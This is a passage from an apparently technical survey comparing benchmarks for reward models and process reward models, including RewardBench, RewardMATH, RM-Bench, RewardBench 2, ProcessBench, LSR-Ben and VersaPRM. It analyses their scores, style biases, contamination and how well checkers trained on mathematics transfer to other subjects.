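Scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, allow a rough check of the formula. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.1% accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2, so the formula predicts 0.901³, or 73%, with four candidates. Malik and colleagues report 79.5%. The formula can also be checked on two generative reward models with published scores in both formats, using four-candidate scores from Chen and colleagues' re-evaluation.

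| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Predicted p³ | Reported with four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 73% | 79.5% |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 69% | 70.1% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-distilled, 32B) | 84.2% | 60% | 71.0% |

All three reported scores are 1 to 11 points above the prediction, as they should be if p³ is a floor. The comparison is loose because the two columns come from different protocols. Lai's team showed the judge two responses at a time. Malik's team tried asking generative models to pick the best of four and to rate each response alone, and kept whichever method worked better for each model. The 79.5% is also an average over six domains, including Ties, a subset with several right answers per question and its own scoring rule, but the other five domains average 79.2%. Uneven difficulty could account for the whole excess. If Gemini never erred on 70% of the prompts and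 judged 67% of the comparisons correctly on the rest, its pairwise accuracy would be 90.1% and its four-candidate accuracy 79%.

The conversion is most useful near the top of a table. Lai's team tested nine large general models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their pairwise scores range from 90.1% to 93.4%, which makes the models look interchangeable. Cubing the scores widens the range to between 73% and 81%.

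### RewardBench and its mathematics pairs

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench in 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. All its test items are pairs. The main part has 2,985 pairs in four sections: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. About 17,200 more pairs from older preference datasets originally counted at half weight.

Many pairs were easy from the start. In one chat subset, the chosen responses come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The eleven highest-ranked open models in the original paper all scored above 96% on ordinary chat. The top twenty models differed much more on harder chat pairs, where many of the rejected responses look good but answer a slightly different question. Their scores there ranged from 47% to 77%.

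The reasoning section covers programming and mathematics. Each of the 984 programming pairs, which span six languages, compares working code with the same code containing a bug. The mathematics split has 447 problems from PRM800K, the step-labeled dataset built on MATH, and Lambert's team gave the two splits equal total weight. For each math problem, the chosen response is the human-written reference solution, and the rejected one is a wrong solution by GPT-4.

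That design confounds correctness with authorship. A reward model can get every pair right by solving the problem, checking the steps, or preferring text that reads like a textbook's answer key. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small generative judge (7 billion parameters) on mathematics, which raised its score on the mathematics split from 86.6% to 96.4%. Adding programming and then safety to the training lowered the score to 92.6%. The split can't show how much of the gain from mathematics training came from better checking of solutions and how much from recognizing the reference style.

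### From one wrong answer to nine

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built a benchmark called RewardMATH to avoid both the single comparison and the difference in authorship. Each problem comes from MATH500 and has one right solution and nine wrong ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which used the benchmark, reports that 14 open and proprietary models supplied the solutions. The right solution is the human one, rewritten by GPT-4 in its own style. A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the right solution above all nine others, so the chance level is 10%. Kim's team considered this rule fairly strict and also reported a softer measure, the average of 1 divided by the right solution's rank.

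*AceMath* reports the strict scores alongside those on RewardBench's mathematics split. The middle column of this table gives the formula's values for k = 9.

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics, one wrong answer | Predicted p⁹ | RewardMATH, nine wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 89% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 75% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1% | 64% | 34.0% |
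| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 62% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 69% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 77% | 68.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 11% | 51.3% |

The first four, which are general-purpose reward models, score about 95% or more on the pairs and between 20% and 37% against nine wrong answers. The extra candidates can explain ArmoRM's score falling from 98.7% to the floor of 89%, but not to 20.5%, so the individual comparisons must also have become harder. Inverting the formula gives 0.205^(1/9) = 0.84, which means ArmoRM's accuracy on a single RewardMATH comparison is at most about 84%. Its error rate per comparison therefore rose from 1.3% to 16% or more.

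The most likely reason is that people wrote the chosen solutions and models wrote the rejected ones. People skip steps when they write out a solution, and Kim and colleagues argue that this makes the chosen solutions in RewardBench visibly different from the machine-written ones. *AceMath* also describes the human solutions as shorter, more concise and less detailed. When a model writes both the right and the wrong solutions, preferring the human style no longer helps a reward model choose the right one.

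The bottom row also supports this explanation. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a process reward model, does badly on RewardBench's pairs but far better on RewardMATH than the formula predicts. *AceMath* suggests that the human-written solutions lack the explicit steps such a model was trained to score. So a difference in style that raised ArmoRM's score lowered this model's, and RewardBench ranks the two in the wrong order for judging machine-written mathematics, which is what a reward model does in practice.

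The two 72-billion-parameter models were specialized, and *AceMath* credits its own model's results to training on right and wrong solutions from many different language models. Both models scored within about 8 points of the prediction, so their pairwise scores were a fair guide once corrected for the number of candidates.

RewardMATH doesn't isolate the effect of style, because Kim's team replaced both the right and the wrong solutions, and the new wrong solutions may contain subtler mistakes. RewardMATH may itself let a model pick out right solutions by their style, since GPT-4 rewrote all of them while the wrong ones came from many models. A cleaner experiment would keep the wrong solutions fixed and change only who wrote the right ones. RewardBench's split is also open to doubt because the RewardMATH project page cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong.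 If such errors reached RewardBench's pairs, a model that judged only correctness would sometimes disagree with the labels, and a score of 98.7% would be suspicious.

Prompted language models did poorly for a different reason. When Kim's team asked them to rate solutions one by one, most gave right and wrong solutions the same rating, and RewardMATH doesn't count a tie as a win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.3% and GPT-4o 26.0%, while most others scored close to zero.

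Ranking first in a group on RewardMATH does little to guarantee good results on other tests either. InternLM2-7B-Reward led the classifiers and PRMs in the original experiments, which Kim's team took as a sign of real robustness in mathematics. But in *AceMath*'s best-of-8 test on MATH500, it scored 79.0%, below the 83.1% that majority voting achieved without a reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 53.4% on RewardBench 2, a broader test.

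### Style against substance

Length and formatting serve as shortcuts well beyond mathematics because they are present in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer response was chosen 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data develop a strong preference for longer responses, even though the preference in the data is mild.

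RM-Bench, which Liu, Yao and colleagues released in 2024, measures how much of a reward model's accuracy depends on style. It starts from 1,327 pairs of a right and a wrong response in chat, code, mathematics and safety. A language model rewrites each response so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per original pair, or 11,943 in all, in three groups:

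- Easy: the right response has the richer style, so a preference for length or formatting helps.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong response has the richer style, so the preference hurts.

A reward model that judged only content would score the same at every difficulty level. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on a widely used preference dataset. Averaged over five training runs, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. On Hard, it therefore preferred a nicely formatted wrong answer to a plain right one more than half the time. A reader who saw only its overall score of 66.9% would not know this.

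The team then changed how much weight each training pair received and retrained the model. The score on Hard rose by 14.2 points and the score on Easy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.4 points, although the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. On RewardBench 2, the retrained model scored 1.4 points lower than the original. Someone choosing by either benchmark's average would see two nearly identical reward models, or slightly prefer the one more easily misled by formatting. A paper that reports RM-Bench should therefore give the Hard score separately. Average scores are also nearing the maximum. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scores 92.8% in Chen's table.

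Rewording is a related check that can be applied to any existing benchmark. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to reward models in small ways that don't change the meaning, and so don't change which response is better. The best reward models of the time lost a substantial part of their accuracy, and some fell significantly below chance. Uncertainty alone would only move a model's accuracy toward 50%, so a model that falls below that has to be following some feature of the text that the rewording reversed.

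Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce this brittleness by training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This cut the drop in performance from rewording by about half on RewardBench's harder chat section, and it helped with kinds of alteration not included in the training. Using the resulting model for alignment also produced better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons with those from a conventionally trained reward model. This suggests that the brittleness matters outside the test too.

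### Prompts that other tests already use

Most reward model benchmarks take their prompts from tests that developers already use to evaluate language models. RewardBench's chat prompts come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chatbots, and its programming problems come from a version of HumanEval, a standard coding test. RewardMATH uses MATH500. Malik and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks and found that only one, a collection of human preferences, used new prompts.

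When a benchmark reuses problems from a popular test, the problems and their solutions may already have spread across the internet and into training data, so a reward model may recognize an answer that it could not have judged. This contamination inflates the score. Reuse also weakens the evidence that a high benchmark score predicts good results in practice. Suppose the benchmark's designers measure practical results by best-of-N on MATH. If the benchmark's prompts also come from MATH, a reward model that has memorized MATH solutions will do well on both, and the two scores will agree even if the benchmark doesn't predict results on new problems.

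Long use of one benchmark has a similar effect even without memorization, because developers keep the changes that raise their score. Malik's team trained a range of reward models and compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for these models and for models from other developers. The two scores agreed less closely for the other developers' models, which the team sees as a possible sign that developers had been optimizing for the older benchmark.

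### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 was a response to these problems. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, narrowed down from about 3,000. Roughly 70% are unpublished questions that people typed to chatbots and agreed to share. Malik's team compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. Twenty models wrote the responses, with some human help. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones.

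The factuality, mathematics and instruction-following items use the labeling methods described earlier: agreement between two judges, majority answers checked by hand, and short programs. In the other two large domains, Focus and safety, the wrong answers are wrong by construction. For Focus, the team used a language model to alter each request slightly, then collected responses to the altered version, which read well but don't answer the original request. The safety items draw on an existing collection of requests that a model should decline, and each item compares one response that declines with three that comply.

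Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 76.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with the 95.0% on RewardBench listed in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1%, compared with 93.1% in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

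Some of this drop may come from the larger number of candidates rather than from the items themselves. By the formula, going from two candidates to four could by itself lower accuracy from 95.0% to 86% for the first model and from 93.1% to 81% for the second. Because these figures are floors, the format accounts for at most about 9 of the 18.5 points that the first model lost and 12 of the 20 that the second lost. The rest must come from the items, because they are harder or offer fewer shortcuts.

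Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score in Malik's results, at 84.1%. Its scores by domain, alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro's, show where models can still improve on the benchmark.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2% | 81.1% |
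| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | 61.9% |

The best reward models score close to the maximum on focus and safety, but precise instruction following remains difficult. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reported 55.0% in that domain for a judge that writes its own criteria and checks them with tools, while the best of the other models it compared reached 41.9%. Choosing a model by its average score can mislead, since the table shows Gemini trailing by almost 5 points overall but leading by 12 in mathematics.

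The highest overall score found as of late 2026 is Skill-RM's, at 85.0%. It rises to 86.0% when the system also receives material specific to each item, such as reference answers or the output of a checking program, which other reward models don't get. Without that material, Skill-RM leads Skywork's model by 0.9 points, which is too little to be good evidence that it is better. The overall score weights the six domains equally, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus. The small domains make the average noisy, with a standard error of about 1.1 points if all six are treated as plain accuracies.

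Papers also report different measurements under the name RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the four candidates but drops Ties, which leaves 1,763 prompts, and sets aside 500 of those for developing its method. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits the same 1,763 prompts into 5,289 pairs and reports pairwise accuracy. Scores from the two formats can't be compared directly. GPT-5's 93.4% in Lai's pairwise results could correspond to any score from about 81% upward with four candidates, so we can't tell from these results whether it is a better judge than Skill-RM, which scored 85.0% with four candidates.

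## Testing error detection outside mathematics

Error-detection tests measure whether a reward model can find what is wrong with a response, which preference benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 don't measure. The first of these tests covered only mathematics. Researchers have since built versions for science, logic and medicine, which can be used to check whether a process reward model (PRM) trained on mathematics works in other subjects.

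### Finding the first wrong step

In a first-error test, a general language model writes which step is the first wrong one, or that there is none. A discriminative PRM scores each step, and the first step to score below a cut-off counts as its answer.

Steps after the first error don't count, for the same reason that Lightman's team stopped labeling there. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when the right value is 3. If the next step doubles x and gets 4, the doubling is valid but the result is wrong, so an annotator could reasonably label the step correct or incorrect. Annotators can agree more easily on the first error because every step before it is correct.

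ProcessBench applies this task to 3,400 solutions, 400 to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which are olympiad-level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The expert annotators hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng's team gave them the reference solutions. Papers such as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still report ProcessBench scores.

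Even within mathematics, scores drop sharply as problems get harder. On a scale from 0 to 100, a PRM that Zheng's team trained on PRM800K had a first-error F1 of 68.2 on GSM8K and 44.3 on the harder Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 fell from 70.8 to 21.0.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors instead of natural ones. GPT-4o altered fully correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce eight kinds of fault, including circular reasoning, contradictions between steps, missing conditions and subtly altered statements. A ninth category has several correct solutions to the same problem and no faults. The benchmark contains 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the alterations valid.

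The PRMBench score is the average of the F1 scores for sound and faulty steps, so it isn't comparable with first-error F1. Random guessing scores about 50. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM in the original experiments, scored 68.2, compared with 83.8 for human volunteers. Many PRMs accepted too many faulty steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the sound steps but caught 21.2% of the faulty ones.

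### LSR-Ben: nine subjects in science and logic

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, extended the first-error task to 3,595 solutions in nine subdomains, each with about 400 solutions. Four are sciences: physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Their problems come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The other five are kinds of logical reasoning:

- deductive, or working out what follows from stated premises;
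- inductive, or inferring a rule from examples;
- abductive, or finding the cause that explains an observation;
- analogical, or choosing the story most like a given one;
- mixed, with problems that may need several of these.

Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, including Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models. One of them, Qwen3-32B, also standardized the breaks between steps in all the solutions. Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution and the type of error. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, and those who marked science solutions had degrees in the relevant subject. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their labels over two rounds. Sun's team kept a solution if at least two annotators agreed in the end, and discarded about 15% of the solutions overall. About half of the remaining solutions contain an error.

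The team tested 13 PRMs and 11 general language models on both benchmarks. The table shows first-error F1 for eight of these models. The LSR-Ben score is the average over the nine subdomains.

| Model | Kind | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM, mathematics | 77.8 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, mathematics | 73.5 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
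| VersaPRM (8B) | PRM, several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | General | 83.4 | 63.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | General | 79.8 | 55.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 72.7 | 50.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 59.3 | 34.5 | 24.8 |

Every model scores lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, and the ranking changes. VersaPRM, trained on reasoning in several subjects, ties for eighth among the 13 PRMs on ProcessBench but comes second on LSR-Ben. On ProcessBench, GPT-5.5 scores below all three mathematics PRMs in the table, but it scores above every PRM on LSR-Ben. Someone choosing a checker for biology answers by ProcessBench score would pick Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B over VersaPRM, although VersaPRM scores higher in biology (44.3 against 33.6) and has about a ninth of the parameters.

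Most of the reordering among PRMs comes from VersaPRM. Across all 13 PRMs, the rank correlation between ProcessBench and LSR-Ben is about 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without VersaPRM, it is 0.87. ProcessBench is therefore a fair guide to which mathematics-trained PRM will do best on LSR-Ben, but VersaPRM, which was trained on broader data, ranks much lower on ProcessBench than on LSR-Ben.

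The LSR-Ben average also hides large differences between subdomains. VersaPRM scores higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in five of the nine, including abductive reasoning (40.0 to 8.5), and lower in physics, chemistry, computer science and deductive reasoning. Each subdomain has only about 200 flawed solutions, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but most of the gaps are much larger.

### Which errors the models miss

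PRMs lose points mostly on flawed solutions. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 63% of first errors and accepted 89% of sound solutions. On LSR-Ben, it accepted 78% of sound solutions but located 18% of the errors.

Sun's team sorted errors by type for the four best PRMs and the four best general models. A model misses an error when it accepts every step up to and including the first wrong one. A knowledge error introduces a false outside fact, such as a wrong claim about how an enzyme works. A factual error contradicts the problem itself, for instance by placing John in London when the problem says he lives in New York.

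| Type of error | Share of all errors | Missed by PRMs | Missed by general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12.1% | 67.2% | 28.9% |
| Factual | 9.4% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| Computational | 8.8% | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Logical | 65.1% | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| All, including others | 100% | 52.7% | 26.6% |

Knowledge errors are the hardest for PRMs to detect. This makes sense, because a PRM can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but it needs some knowledge of biology to reject a false claim about an enzyme. Training on several subjects doesn't seem to fix the problem. VersaPRM, which was trained this way, missed 69.6% of knowledge errors, nearly as many as the 72.5% that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed.

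Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Four of the five logical subdomains contain no knowledge errors, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has its lowest score, 8.5, in one of them. It also missed 52.7% of computational errors, which occur mainly in chemistry and physics and should be the kind most familiar to a model trained on mathematics.

General models flagged a sound step before the real error in 28.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 22.7% for the PRMs. GPT-5.5 did so in 41.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, since PRMs tend to overlook errors and general models tend to report too many.

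### Whether mathematics training is to blame

Sun and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs fail to generalize to scientific and logical reasoning. The scores are too low for a user to rely on these PRMs in those subjects. However, the change of subject may not have caused the drop, because LSR-Ben differs from ProcessBench in several other ways.

All 11 general models, none trained specifically to check mathematics, scored 20 to 30 points lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench. The five mathematics-trained PRMs that scored above 55 on ProcessBench lost 38 to 49 points. With the general models as a rough baseline, perhaps 25 points of a typical PRM's drop reflect a harder test, leaving 13 to 24 to explain. Training on mathematics is the obvious explanation, but many of the general models are also much larger and contain more knowledge of other subjects. Comparing models of similar size partly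 controls for these differences. Qwen3-8B fell from 59.3 to 34.5, while the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zheng's team trained on PRM800K fell from 56.5 to 18.7. However, that PRM was built on Qwen2.5-Math, which already specialized in mathematics before its reward-model training.

One difference is solution length, which averages 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench. More steps give a checker more chances to go wrong. Suppose a checker judges each step correctly with probability q, independently of the others. It accepts a sound solution of n steps with probability qⁿ, and it finds an error at step k with probability qᵏ, since it must also accept the k − 1 steps before it. With q = 0.95, its F1 is 75 on a test of 7-step solutions where any error is at step 4. On 14-step solutions where any error is at step 7, its F1 falls to 57, even though it judges each step just as accurately.

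Longer solutions could explain most of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's drop in accuracy on sound solutions, but little of its drop on flawed ones. If its rate of false alarms per step stayed the same, the extra steps would lower its accuracy on sound solutions from 89% to about 80%, close to the 78% observed. The additional false alarms would lower its accuracy on flawed solutions by only a few points, but that accuracy fell from 63% to 18%. Scores within LSR-Ben don't follow length closely either. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 36.7 on both the mixed problems, which average 8.0 steps, and the deductive ones, which average 21.1.

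Difficulty fits the pattern better. The PRM that Zheng's team trained located 53% of errors on GSM8K but only 30% on Omni-MATH, where it still accepted 86% of sound solutions. Harder mathematics therefore produces the same kind of failure as a new subject, and nobody has put the problems in the two benchmarks on a common difficulty scale.

The labels and cut-offs also differ. ProcessBench's annotators had reference solutions and discarded twice as large a share of items as LSR-Ben's did. In LSR-Ben, 23.6% of the labels rest on two votes out of three, so more of them may be wrong, which would lower every model's score. Sun's team also tuned the cut-offs of five PRMs, including VersaPRM and Universal-PRM-7B, on 40 labeled solutions from each subdomain, and used the other PRMs' own verdicts. A PRM with an untuned cut-off might rank steps sensibly but still accept too many. Tuning may have helped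 VersaPRM reach second place, but a lack of tuning can't explain the whole drop, since Universal-PRM-7B was also tuned and lost the most points.

### Tests that include both mathematics and other subjects

A fairer comparison uses the same benchmark and procedure for mathematics and other subjects. Three benchmarks come close, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has scores on all three.

MR-Ben has 5,975 human-labeled items in several subjects. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) used its first-error task. Song's team built a science extension of PRMBench by planting errors in physics, chemistry and biology solutions, much as in mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which has 1,236 solutions, averaging about 4,400 tokens, by models that reason at length before answering.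 The checker must find every faulty section, not only the first. The three benchmarks use different measures, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Benchmark | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MR-Ben | 55.5 | 19.0 (logic) to 39.5 (chemistry) |
| PRMBench and its science extension | 65.5 | 65.8 (biology) to 66.9 (physics) |
| DeltaBench | 29.6 | 28.9 on average |

MR-Ben supports the conclusion of Sun's team, since the gap remains when the benchmark and the measure stay the same. PRMBench and DeltaBench don't support it. On PRMBench, this PRM does equally well in science and mathematics, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B does better in science, scoring 71.1 to 73.7 compared with 68.2 in mathematics. However, the science solutions are only about half as long, which may offset a real loss, and errors inserted on request may be more obvious than natural ones. The average across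 all the PRMs tested was about two points lower in science. On DeltaBench, this PRM does poorly in every domain, including mathematics, so its training hasn't prepared it even for mathematical reasoning in this longer style.

The results make it likely that the change of subject itself causes mathematics-trained PRMs to find fewer natural errors, but they don't show how much of the drop on LSR-Ben it explains. To measure this, researchers would need to collect mathematical and non-mathematical solutions from the same generators, split them into steps in the same way and have them annotated under the same rules. They would then match the two sets on number of steps, position of the first error and difficulty, measured by how often the generators reach the right answer. They would also train two PRMs from the same base model, one on mathematics and one on an equal number of examples from many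 subjects. If the mathematics PRM's performance fell more than the other's between the matched mathematical and non-mathematical solutions, the difference would be due to its training.

This kind of matching is practical. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a step-level benchmark for medical reasoning, includes an experiment on what each type of error adds to a PRM's training. It compares removing every training example that contains the error type with removing the same number of other examples, matched on source, severity, length and number of errors.

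### From symbolic training data to mathematics

Transfer can also run the other way, from training outside mathematics to a test inside it. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, made training data with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They generated a correct chain of deductions, corrupted one step, and in most cases used the prover to confirm that the new conclusion didn't follow from the steps before it. They then recomputed the later steps as if the false conclusion were true and translated the chain into ordinary language. They therefore knew where the first error was without needing annotators.

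Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on this data and tested it on ProcessBench. F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000, although the examples contained no mathematical derivations. They call the signal "weak but nontrivial". All six PRMs that Zheng's team tested scored higher, the lowest at 26.6.

The untrained model is also a poor baseline. When Zheng's team prompted an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model located 41.9% of the errors in MATH solutions but accepted only 2.7% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 5.1. A model that initially reports errors in nearly every solution can raise its F1 considerably just by learning that some solutions are correct. Training another copy on the same chains with the error labels moved to random steps would show how much of the gain comes from learning to check reasoning.

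Pisano and Navigli ran a better-controlled test. They used planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, in which a program can check whether each move is legal and leads toward the goal. This gave them about a million labeled steps. They trained PRMs on an existing mathematics dataset, with and without the puzzles, and also continued training the finished Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the puzzles alone.

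| Starting point | ProcessBench, without and with puzzles | MR-Ben outside mathematics, without and with puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 30.4 to 44.0 | 4.6 to 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 60.6 to 62.9 | 27.6 to 33.5 |
| Finished Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 to 73.6 | 28.2 to 31.8 |

Adding puzzles to the training data helped most where the original labels were weakest. Part of that gain came from flagging errors more readily. On MATH problems, adding puzzles raised the share of errors located by the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data from 20.0% to 34.7%, but lowered its accuracy on correct solutions from 96.8% to 88.9%. The puzzles also increased the total amount of training data, and no comparison model was trained on an equal amount of extra mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that puzzles help more than extra mathematics would.

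Training on puzzles made almost no difference to the strongest PRM's performance in mathematics and a modest difference in other domains. Sun's team also found a modest difference on LSR-Ben, where the version trained on puzzles scored 28.8 and the original scored 26.5.

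## Testing whether one training method beats another outside mathematics

PRMs trained on mathematics did badly on LSR-Ben's science and logic problems, but an ORM trained on the same mathematics might have done just as badly. To learn which kind of supervision works better in law or biology, researchers have to train both on the same solutions from those subjects. They also need step labels for those solutions to train the PRM.

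### Step labels for 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the first open training set with step labels in many subjects. Their questions come from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam that also supplied LSR-Ben's science problems. They took up to 500 questions from each of its 14 subject categories and used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write 16 solutions to each question. After they discarded solutions that ran too long or had no readable final answer, 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions remained.

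A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then labeled the steps of each solution, stopping at the first bad one, as in PRM800K. Its instructions included the correct answer and defined a bad step as one that is wrong, hard to verify, off topic or a dead end. It labeled no step as bad in 44% of the solutions.

To check these labels, the team read 90 solutions, 30 that the labeler had passed and 60 that it had faulted. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the faults. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions in the dataset have correct labels, which they consider comparable to the accuracy of PRM800K's human labels. With a sample of 90, the margin of error on that estimate is about 9 points either way.

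When the team removed both the correct answer and the definitions from the labeler's instructions, agreement on the passed solutions fell from 83% to 7%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two removals, but a labeler without the correct answer has to judge whether a solution is right, which is the same task the reward model will face. The method is therefore hard to extend to questions with no answer key.

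### What training on many subjects added

The team trained a Llama model on PRM800K, then trained it further on the new data to produce VersaPRM. They tested it on 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions, about 150 per subject, and chose each answer by a weighted vote among 16 candidate solutions.

The table shows the accuracy of majority voting and how many points each of three PRMs added to it. The Qwen PRM is the one Zheng's team trained on PRM800K for ProcessBench, and the next column shows VersaPRM before its multi-subject training.

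| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen PRM (mathematics) | VersaPRM's starting point (mathematics) | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
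| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Business | 61.3% | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Economics | 62.0% | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Health | 63.4% | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Other | 55.5% | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

The mathematics-trained PRMs help in mathematics, physics and chemistry and add little elsewhere. In law, the Qwen PRM's gain is equivalent to half a question out of 145. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 1.3 points for it in law, but in the full results that figure is for the Math-Shepherd PRM. In the nine categories farthest from mathematics, the five mathematics-trained PRMs in the experiment added between 0.1 and 0.9 points on average, while VersaPRM added 3.3.

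Multi-subject training improved the results in every category. The gain in law was about 11 questions, while the gain in history was only about two and could easily be chance. History also had the fewest training questions, 81.

Some of VersaPRM's advantage could come from training on questions in MMLU-Pro's format. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one copy on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both training sets used the same format, but the copy trained on the mixed sample did better, even on mathematics questions. The variety of subjects therefore helped, separately from the format.

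Transfer from mathematics is sometimes stronger than this. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics performed about as well on code generation as PRMs trained for it. The two results are compatible, because law and history are less like mathematics than programming is.

VersaPRM shows that a PRM benefits from training on more subjects, but Zeng's team didn't train an ORM on the same solutions. They based their case for using a PRM on earlier work in mathematics.

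### Four reward models under one protocol

Lee and colleagues ran the missing comparison by training all four types of reward model (discriminative and generative ORMs and PRMs) on the VersaPRM questions and solutions. The ORMs learned from the answer key and the PRMs from the Llama step labels.

In the main experiment, all four types started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The team trained each type five times with different random seeds, as Dietterich's analysis requires for comparing training methods, and averaged the results.

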